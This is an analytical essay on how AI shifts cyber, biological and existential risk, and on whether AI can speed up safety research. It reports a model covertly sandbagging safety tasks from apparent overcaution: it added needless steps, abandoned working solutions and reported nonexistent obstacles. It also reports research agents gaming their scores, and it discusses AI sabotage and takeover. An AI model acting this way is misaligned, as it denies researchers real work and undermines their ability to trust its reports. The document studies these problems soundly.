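Companies can block dangerous requests to models they run themselves, but they can't reliably do so with open-weight models, which people can download and modify. Britain's AI Security Institute thinks such models may reach comparable hacking ability in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. In 2025 tests, the institute found open-weight models six to ten months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and the gap had since narrowed. Defenders can therefore expect a head start of months, but open-source maintainers have a queue that would take years to clear at their recent pace.

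AI-assisted attacks outside the laboratory are also increasing. Organisations reported more of them to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Late that month an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but the investigation is not finished.

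International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that, according to the NCSC, AI made the recent attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It did not give attackers new abilities, and the weaknesses they exploited were not new. An organisation that leaves old weaknesses open will therefore gain little from a programme that finds new ones before attackers do.

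### What AI has done for biological attackers

A biological attack requires physical work, and so far AI has given beginners little measurable help with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models, while the others relied on the internet. A core set of tasks was completed by 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

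The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have lowered a novice's chances of success by about a quarter, or it may have more than doubled them.

Models such as o3 could already give expert written advice, so good advice alone evidently doesn't give beginners practical laboratory skills. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and AI has advanced considerably since then. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training, who may be better able to use the advice.

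AI has made clearer progress in design. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, work that usually needs specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five chosen targets, though specialised models had helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. Binding is an early step towards a drug, and a protein that binds may still be toxic, break down too quickly or fail to treat the disease.

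### Screening, detection and vaccines

Better protein design also creates a problem for companies that make DNA to order. Many of them check orders against known dangerous sequences, but an AI-designed protein may do the same harm with a sequence that looks different. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. They warned the software's suppliers before publishing, and the updated tools caught on average about 97 percent of the versions that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it isn't known how many would have been dangerous.

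This is the closest biology comes to a software patch, because a few suppliers update a program and the public doesn't have to do anything. But the update works only when the company filling an order screens that order.

Detecting an outbreak early is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every week, a government that notices four weeks sooner has one sixteenth as many cases to deal with. *METAGENE-1* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a model trained on more than 1.5 trillion letters of genetic code from wastewater, which recognised fragments of human pathogens better than earlier models did. *Advancing Real-time Infectious Disease Forecasting Using Large Language Models* (Du et al., 2025) describes a model that predicted Covid-19 hospital admissions in US states one to three weeks ahead more accurately than leading existing forecasts.

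Both systems are useful, but neither has detected a new epidemic. Du and colleagues tested theirs on past data about a disease already known to be spreading. No model can find a virus in wastewater unless somebody collects the samples and pays to sequence them.

AI can also propose treatments. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Swanson and colleagues used a team of AI agents, with some human guidance, to design 92 nanobodies, small proteins that work like antibodies. Two bound better to recent variants of the Covid-19 virus.

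Vaccine design, though, was already quick. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on January 13, 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised it on December 18, more than eleven months later, and most people waited longer for a dose. Almost all of that time went on manufacturing and trials, so an AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days.

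AI could save more time by predicting which candidates will fail, or by helping scientists prepare vaccines against whole families of viruses before an outbreak. That work needs funding in advance, but in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects worth almost $500 million to develop mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna makes.

### Which side gains

AI has so far done more visible harm in computer security than in biology, even though defences are much easier to deploy in computer security. Once a software patch exists, companies can send it to millions of computers within days, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. But attacks are also easier in computer security, because an exploit can be copied with almost no effort, while a biological attacker needs equipment, materials and practical skill.

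At present, the difficulty of carrying out a biological attack therefore protects people more than AI does. This protection is fragile because attacks could become easier before defences improve. Suppose AI and laboratory robots remove the need for practical skill within three years, but faster trials and factories take eight. Humanity would then be exposed for five years to weapons that could kill far more people than any cyberattack so far. Screening DNA orders could cover part of the gap because companies can improve it quickly. Stockpiles of protective masks could also help because masks work before anyone has identified the virus.

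In computer security, defenders have gained most where they had the best model first and controlled the code they needed to repair, as with HAWK and Firefox. Attackers have gained where organisations were slow to fix known weaknesses, which is much more common. The record covers only about eight months, and nobody knows how many attacks Project Glasswing prevented, so it can't show which side is ahead overall.

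Glasswing shows that giving defenders a head start is different from launching a model earlier. Its partners benefited because they had Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. If Anthropic had built the model a year sooner, its rivals might well have caught up a year sooner too, leaving defenders with no more of a head start. Defenders would have fixed some old flaws earlier, which matters if human attackers were already exploiting them. But maintainers would also have had a year less to prepare for the flood of reports. To get more protection from the same model, Anthropic could have kept it restricted for longer or paid for more people to write and check patches.

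## Whether AI can speed up the research that makes AI safe

In the earlier examples, people did all the safety work, so a year of delay reduced the danger by a fixed amount. If AI can do much of that work, a year of delay could reduce the danger far more. But AI also speeds up research on making AI more capable, which brings superintelligence closer, so the outcome depends on which kind of research it speeds up more.

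Suppose superintelligence is six years away at the pace of human researchers, and launching it without further safety work would carry a 10 percent risk. Suppose also that each year's worth of safety work at human speed removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| Capability research | Safety research | Years until launch | Years' worth of safety work | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | Human speed | 6 | 6 | 5.3% |
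| Twice as fast | Twice as fast | 3 | 6 | 5.3% |
| Twice as fast | Human speed | 3 | 3 | 7.3% |
| Twice as fast | Four times as fast | 3 | 12 | 2.8% |

If AI doubles the speed of both capability and safety research, the launch is as dangerous as before but comes three years sooner, which avoids three years of background hazard. If it speeds up only capability research, the launch becomes more dangerous. The value of a deliberate pause depends only on the speed of safety research. An extra year of pause removes 10 percent of the remaining danger if safety research runs at human speed, and 34 percent if it runs four times as fast.

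### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two competing feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems help developers build more capable ones. In the other, developers use systems that are already safe to improve safety, which lets them safely use more capable systems that can do better safety work. Safety here includes alignment research, judging how dangerous a new system would be, and holding back when it is too dangerous. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop or to restrain it.

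The best time to use AI for safety research is what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AI systems could greatly improve safety but could not overpower humanity even if they tried, given the defences around them. If people can pause AI development only for a limited time, there is a case for pausing then, because an earlier pause would leave most of the work to humans and a later one would mean working with systems that could take over. Shane Legg doubted in 2008 that anyone could solve the safety problem without a concrete design to study, which also supports waiting until then.

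This argument supports stopping at the right moment, not rushing to get there, because reaching the sweet spot a year sooner doesn't make it last longer. Carlsmith also accepts that saving restraint for later could backfire. Early pauses would give companies and governments practice, and there is good reason to doubt developers who race toward danger while promising to stop at the last moment.

There may be no sweet spot. If any system clever enough to solve alignment is also clever enough to take over, developers need to solve most of the problem before they can safely ask for help. MIRI's leaders hold roughly this view. In early 2024 they thought people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence and then leave alignment to the smarter humans, which would probably require a long pause. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that humanity's survival depends on every developer staying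 within safe limits. Even if one company used the sweet spot well, a rival could go past it.

### How fast the capability loop is running

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the rate on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration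 to AI, though with much uncertainty.

The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most useful, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. If METR is right, a sweet spot could be short unless developers choose to stay in it.

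In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but the estimate doesn't contradict the overall figure. If AI makes half of a job 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up capability research by that much, bringing launch closer, but can make only a quarter of safety research 12 times as fast. Safety research then goes 1.3 times as fast, and researchers finish about 30 percent less of it before launch than they would have without AI.

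### Choosing the right experiments

Computing time is expensive, so a researcher who chooses better experiments makes faster progress with the same equipment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI systems with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI or the expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding model ran every experiment, so programming skill made no difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip.

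Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. Before then, it doubled every fourteen months.

The quality of the final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no similar acceleration. AI's speed at reaching a good result has therefore improved much faster than the quality of its final results. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the AI submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. They found none in the human experts' submissions either, which suggests that 40 hours on one chip gives neither humans nor AI much reason to be original.

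Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the problems, so the AI had to work out for itself whether it was making progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts never attempted the harder version. But safety researchers often have no score to work from, so a real drop of that size would slow safety research more than capability research.

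The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from luck. The best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Mistaking luck for improvement mostly wastes money in capability research, but in safety research it could lead a company to believe that a dangerous system is ready to launch.

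### AI systems doing alignment research

People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model label examples and training a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. Suppose the weak model gets 60 percent of answers right, and the stronger model would get 80 percent if it were trained on correct labels. A method that gets the stronger model to 70 percent using the weak model's labels recovers half the gap.

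*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving this problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000. They worked 800 hours in total, far longer than the two humans could have, but a laboratory can buy more AI hours much more easily than it can hire researchers.

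The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, though another of their methods failed on coding. The gain did not carry over when Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a real product, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production equipment. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the method badly, but also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

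In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported results that carried over better. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. The best methods reduced all ten on tests the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged other abilities, but their check could miss a drop of about ten points. For five of the faults, instruction-following scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points.

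For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. However, the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which is better evidence that AI can do this kind of work without expert guidance.

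The test closest to real development used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 ways to improve the early model's behaviour. With the best method, the model scored 65 percent on an automated audit in which another AI invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour. The released version, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet 5 chose methods by their scores on this audit, so the 65 percent probably overstates how well its best method works. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that such audits are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

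### Why safety research is hard to grade

The agents in both experiments could try hundreds of ideas because they had a score showing which ones had worked. Capability researchers can usually check whether a new model solves more problems, but much of safety research has no such score. Researchers need to know what a model believes to tell whether it is lying, and they have to predict the behaviour of something nobody has built to tell whether a method will work on a superintelligence.

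Even decisions about what to study are hard to grade. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models which of two safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed strong opinions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human expert would agree 77 percent of the time, even though they had deliberately chosen the pairs with the clearest answers. So AI is worse than human experts at this task, and the experts themselves aren't a very reliable standard.

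Tests can also mislead. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked against a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Wen and colleagues' agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. One was to change a single answer and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in only 2.4 percent of their agents' attempts, and none of it produced a winning method, but they warn that a future AI researcher more intent on high scores could do much worse.

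They also expect feedback to get slower. Their agents could test a fix in about half an hour, but some failures may appear only after a system has worked by itself for days. Researchers may need many such runs to see one. Alignment could then keep improving but fall further behind capability.

### When the researcher might be misaligned

An AI that does safety research may have the faults it is supposed to help remove. Carlsmith worries that a system with aims of its own could sabotage safety research while working normally on capabilities. In November 2026, OpenAI reported a similar gap between safety and capabilities work in its model GPT-6 Astra, though the motive was probably different.

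IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that in August, OpenAI staff noticed Astra adding needless steps to safety work, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher made no progress for days on a project about AI sabotage, then advanced rapidly after switching to another model. OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like capability research. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 percent in the capability version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

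The gap was still 5 points after OpenAI excluded open refusals, but it fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI excluded every case in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Some safety research looks like wrongdoing, such as training a model to escape detection so that others can learn to catch it. Marcus Williams, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, suggests that the model found the tasks objectionable but didn't want to refuse openly. Telling it to be careful made the gap 50 percent larger. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning.

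If overcaution is the cause, training models to avoid harm could make them worse at safety research. At the rates OpenAI measured, AI would do five eighths as much safety work as capability work with the same effort. Hidden failures do more damage than slow work, because researchers may conclude that a good method doesn't work when the AI never properly tried it.

This particular problem may be fixable. The gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and it disappeared when OpenAI subtracted the effect of one set of training data from the finished model. But that isn't a normal way to train a model, and OpenAI has not found the exact cause. Researchers can use an older model for safety work in the meantime, but it will be less capable than the models their colleagues use.

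### Is checking easier than producing?

People don't have to trust a researcher whose work they can check. Two groups confirmed the enormous Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. On a smaller scale, Wen and colleagues found that understanding and checking their agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. If that holds for safety research in general, AI can produce most of the ideas while people decide which to accept.

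A formal proof is the easiest kind of result to verify, because a computer can check it against an exact statement of what it should prove. But nobody knows how to write such a statement for "this system will never turn against people". The evidence that a system is safe comes mostly from tests, and a safety method can pass those tests and still fail in conditions nobody tried.

AI can also propose so many methods that researchers with imperfect checks accept more bad ones than good ones. Suppose researchers propose 100 methods, 10 of which work, and their checks pass every good method and 5 percent of the bad ones. They accept 10 good methods and four or five bad ones. If AI adds another 900 methods, none of which work, researchers using the same checks accept 10 good methods and about 50 bad ones. Open-source maintainers had a similar problem when Anthropic's models found flaws faster than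 the maintainers could deal with the reports.

Wen and colleagues expect that if developers reward AI only for results, it will start producing ideas that are hard to check. One remedy they propose is to train it to explain its work in ways people can follow. Carlsmith's short answer in a follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is that "we have a real shot; there are a lot of ways we can fail."

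### From test scores to risk

Nobody has measured how much risk a year of safety research removes. METR measured the speed of capability research, while Wen et al. and Chen et al. measured how much AI could improve scores on particular tests. To estimate from those scores how much risk has fallen, researchers would need to know how much of the danger comes from the kinds of failure the tests detect.

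Suppose the step risk is 5 percent, and one percentage point of it comes from failures researchers can already test for. AI might remove that point in a year. But if the other four points come from failures nobody can yet grade, the risk could still be close to 4 percent four years later, when the first year's pace would have brought it to zero. Formulas for the best launch date depend on how fast the risk falls, so using the first year's rate would give a date when launching was still far too dangerous.

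Present evidence therefore supports a high rate of progress on faults that researchers can already measure, but there is very little evidence about other faults. A useful next step would be to measure whether the fixes AI finds for one model survive the further training that makes it more capable. If they don't, researchers will have to repeat much of the work for every new model, and the gains from faster research will add up more slowly than the test scores suggest.

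## Growth models and technological maturity

Advanced AI could bring new weapons as well as new protections, so the case for building it early depends partly on whether the hazard rate falls once technology is advanced enough.

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought the risk of self-destruction might fall. He imagined many planets where intelligent life discovers science, soon gains the power to destroy itself, and then either limits how it uses that power or dies out. He called the dangerous stage the "time of perils". The philosopher Derek Parfit expressed a similar hope in *On What Matters* (2011), writing that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries, and that our descendants could then spread through the galaxy. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may become more patient and prudent with age.

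In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad turns the idea into a simple model. Existential risk is r per century for N centuries, then drops to a much lower level. Humanity reaches the safer period with probability (1 − r)^N. If r is 20 percent, that probability is 64 percent when the high-risk period lasts two centuries, 33 percent for five, and about one in 70,000 for fifty.

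If advanced AI ended the perils after one century instead of five, it would raise the chance of reaching safety from 33 to 80 percent, before counting the risk of building it. The gain is much smaller if the background hazard is at its middle estimate of 0.01 percent a year, or about 1 percent a century. The chance then rises from about 95 to 99 percent, which would justify a risk of just under 4 percent from building the AI. The middle estimate of the risk from launching superintelligence was higher, at 5 percent.

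### Technological maturity and the vulnerable world

Bostrom calls a civilisation technologically mature when it has nearly all the capabilities that physics and economics allow. It would have the best possible defences but would also know how to make the most destructive weapons possible.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but a black ball destroys the civilisation that draws it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made them from household materials, cities might not have survived their discovery.

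Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police can't reliably prevent crimes, no world authority can solve global problems, and a few people would cause mass destruction if they could. He claimed only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He also counted the death of 15 percent of humanity as devastation, so humanity might survive some black balls.

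Advanced AI could help humanity leave that condition, for example by detecting secret weapons work. But the same surveillance could support the kind of inescapable totalitarian regime that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. AI could also make black balls easier to draw, since even a perfectly obedient system could help someone create a plague. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger of superintelligence is that it gives people power and lowers the barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not the system escapes control.

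Technological maturity would end the danger from new inventions, because almost nothing would be left to invent. The state risk from existing technologies would remain. A mature civilisation with a constant hazard rate of one in a million a year would last a million years on average.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad thinks people who believe in the time of perils have mostly assumed that risk will fall. They say existential risk is high because technology has become so destructive. But future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will keep rising, and they need to explain why it won't.

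Thorstad finds Sagan and Ord's appeal to growing wisdom too vague. If nations became so united that every government cared about all of humanity, a government that represents 5 percent of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as it does now. Thorstad thinks their argument needs a far larger change. Governments could also become more patient, for instance by appointing officials to speak for future generations, but voters may reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

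The required fall in risk is large because a modest one doesn't make the future very long. Suppose the perils last two centuries at 20 percent risk each, and this century's risk is cut to 18 percent. That adds about 16 centuries to humanity's expected future if later risk is 0.1 percent a century, but only 1.6 if later risk is 1 percent.

Thorstad does not examine whether AI could cause the fall in risk. In a footnote he mentions Bostrom's suggestion that AI might put civilisation under a single authority able to manage every existential risk, but says the question is too large for the paper. His earlier post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), also covers only arguments that don't appeal to AI. So he hasn't refuted the AI argument, but its supporters must also explain why risk would fall. AI would have to make nearly every danger, including dangers from AI itself,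 extremely unlikely for a very long time, not just prevent some wars or cure some diseases.

### Why moving faster can be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the risk does eventually fall, faster technological progress can improve humanity's chances even when it makes the near future more dangerous. They start with a world where the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Call that level A and its hazard rate δ(A). The chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X), where the cumulative risk X is the whole area under the hazard curve:

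X = ∫ δ(A) dt

If technology keeps advancing, it passes through each level once, so the same area can be added up level by level instead of year by year. Let s(A) be the speed of progress at level A. Since s = dA/dt, the time spent on a small step dA is dA/s, and

X = ∫ [δ(A) / s(A)] dA

X is the sum, over all levels of technology, of the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time humanity spends there. Doubling the speed of progress halves that time and leaves the hazard rates unchanged, so it halves X. For example, if technology has three dangerous stages that each last fifty years at normal speed, and is perfectly safe afterwards, doubling the speed cuts the time in danger from 150 years to 75.

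| Stage | Hazard rate | Added to X at normal speed | Added to X at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1% a year | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Middle | 0.4% a year | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Late | 0.1% a year | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Total | | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Chance of survival | | 74% | 86% |

The faster society is safer overall but riskier at first. Over the first fifty years, it has a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 5 percent for the slower one, because it reaches the middle stage sooner. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology even when concern for the long term is not.

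If the hazard rate doesn't fall fast enough, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Temporarily faster growth can't change that, but it may bring the catastrophe forward, which matters because a civilisation that lasts ten thousand years is surely better than one that lasts two hundred. Permanently faster growth can sometimes make survival possible. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to 1/A. If technology grows by the same amount each generation, the hazards add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without limit. If technology doubles each generation, they add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which never exceeds 2.

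Permanent stagnation would also make catastrophe certain, because the hazard rate would stay above zero and never fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be lower than it is now, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and repeating them enough times would presumably end in catastrophe.

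This is a weak argument against a short pause, which adds only a few years of background hazard. The formula also gives no reason to reject a pause if technology later catches up with its old path. Humanity would then have spent some years with less advanced technology, which is safer if the hazard rate is currently rising.

### How wealth could buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect the hazard rate to fall: people are willing to give up more for safety as they get richer.

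In their model, A is also the most that society could consume. It actually consumes C = A·x, where x is between 0 and 1, and gives up the rest by banning risky kinds of production or paying for protections such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale. Because α is positive, better technology is always more dangerous if policy stays the same. Because β is greater than 1, each further sacrifice adds less safety than the one before. The condition β > α means that society can become safer by holding consumption steady as technology improves. With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, doubling technology doubles the hazard rate. Holding consumption steady then means halving x, which divides the hazard rate by four, so overall it falls by half.

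A planner chooses x to make people's lives go as well as possible over time, giving less weight to later years. How much the planner will pay for safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Once society is rich enough for safety measures to be worthwhile, the best policy satisfies

C^(1−γ) = β · δ · V

where V is the value of civilisation's future. The left side is the benefit of consuming slightly more, in proportion to what people already consume. The right side is the expected loss from the extra danger. If γ is greater than 1, the benefit shrinks as people get richer while V approaches a ceiling, so the hazard rate has to fall. At γ = 1.5, it eventually halves each time consumption quadruples.

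Survival is possible in this model if and only if γ > 1. When γ = 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the total hazard over time to stay finite. When γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a positive level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5, a mid-range estimate from macroeconomics.

The hazard rate first rises, while people are too poor to sacrifice anything for safety, and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution. Faster growth shortens the dangerous period. It also gives people more reason to protect themselves now, because they can expect a richer future.

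In the simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall about 25 years from now, which gives humanity a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If the leap came from AI and added more than about 1.1 percentage points of step risk, it would lower the overall chance of survival. A hazard rate of 0.1 percent is at the top of the plausible range, and a lower rate would make the leap less valuable.

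With the simulation's values, the hazard rate declines slowly, eventually halving about every 170 years, and roughly nine tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to make the curve easy to see, so these figures aren't a forecast, but they show that a Kuznets curve doesn't have to produce the short time of perils that Thorstad says is needed.

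### Would richer societies actually pay?

Thorstad was responding to an earlier version of the model, in Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. That version divided the economy into one sector that made consumer goods and another that made safety, and it treated consumption as the source of danger. Thorstad objected that the dangers people fear most, such as rogue AI and engineered disease, are driven by technological progress, not consumption. The 2024 version meets that objection by making the hazard rate depend directly on technology.

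He also doubted that spending more can always buy safety. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth, for example, could also deflect them towards it. A rich society that doesn't know how to align a superintelligence also can't simply buy the answer. The newer model doesn't resolve this doubt, because it assumes β > α. Otherwise, society could become safer only by consuming less and less, and catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. In the 2020 draft, Aschenbrenner also found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

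In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objects that the model treats safety policy as a single decision by all of humanity. Real governments compete, and each bears only part of the loss from a global catastrophe. In the model, if every government counts only a twentieth of the value of civilisation's future when it decides what to spend on safety, the hazard rate in the distant future is about eleven times as high, using the simulation's parameter values. The rate still falls towards zero, but humanity is much less likely to survive until it is low.

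Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy may be far from ideal, but argue that growth still brings safety spending forward if governments eventually weigh its costs and benefits properly. Slowing technology would then lower the total risk only if policy failure is severe and lasting. This argument depends heavily on governments eventually getting policy right, yet experts doubt that nuclear states will adopt safeguards they could already afford.

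Danger can also make people less willing to invest in safety. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that a higher risk of extinction makes societies more impatient, because they are less likely to enjoy the benefits of long-term investments. If people discount the future by 2 percent a year, a steady income of $1 a year is worth $50 today. Adding a hazard rate of 0.1 percent lowers that to about $48, while adding 10 percent lowers it to about $8. The effect is small at ordinary estimates of the background hazard but could be large in a crisis, when safety matters most.

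In a later interview with Epoch AI, Trammell questioned the assumption that wealth makes people cautious, saying that new products could make them less willing to give up consumption for safety. More of the same goods eventually satisfies people, so someone with ten horses gains little from an eleventh. But AI might invent pills that prevent ageing or devices that produce intense pleasure, and people might accept a higher chance of disaster to get them sooner. Trammell thinks that so far, wealth has usually made people more cautious on balance. Richer societies have spent a larger share of their income on medicine, for example, although that share has recently fallen slightly in some countries.

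### When faster technology makes catastrophe certain

The result that speed is safer can fail completely if some protections don't speed up with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is technology multiplied by a factor x that falls with calendar time:

δ = A · x, where x = (1 + t)^(−2)

Here x might represent safety policies that improve over time, regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2). The area under that curve is finite only if k is less than 1.

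With k = 1/2, for instance, X is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14 percent. With k = 3/2, X is infinite and survival is impossible. The hazard rate falls towards zero in both cases, so people would see the world become safer every year even with k = 3/2, but the rate would fall too slowly to keep X finite.

Treaties may be like this, because states need time to learn whether they can trust one another. The same may be true of some alignment research if researchers have to watch a system for years to find out whether it stays safe. But the example will fit less well if AI can do much of the safety research itself.

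### Step risk and the best speed

To model danger that comes from developing a technology rather than having it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If technology moves twice as fast and policy doesn't change, the yearly hazard is multiplied by 2^ζ, but each stretch of progress takes half as long, so the total risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

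If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, because each invention carries the same risk whenever it happens. The economist Charles Jones assumes this in his models of AI risk. If ζ is greater than 1, rushing makes each invention more dangerous. That seems plausible for AI, since developers who move quickly have less time to learn from one system before they build the next.

A policy response can reverse the answer. The table shows how doubling the speed of a short stretch of progress changes the risk it creates, using the model's formula with β = 2 and γ = 1.5 and assuming that society already spends on safety.

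| ζ | Policy doesn't change | Best policy response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times the risk | 0.54 times |
| 1 | The same risk | 0.57 times |
| 2 | 2 times the risk | 0.66 times |

The right-hand column depends on one safety measure covering many experiments at once, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner say doesn't always happen. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works equally well however many biology laboratories are operating, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. If developers have to repeat their alignment work for each new AI model, that work is more like protective equipment, and rushing is more dangerous than the table suggests.

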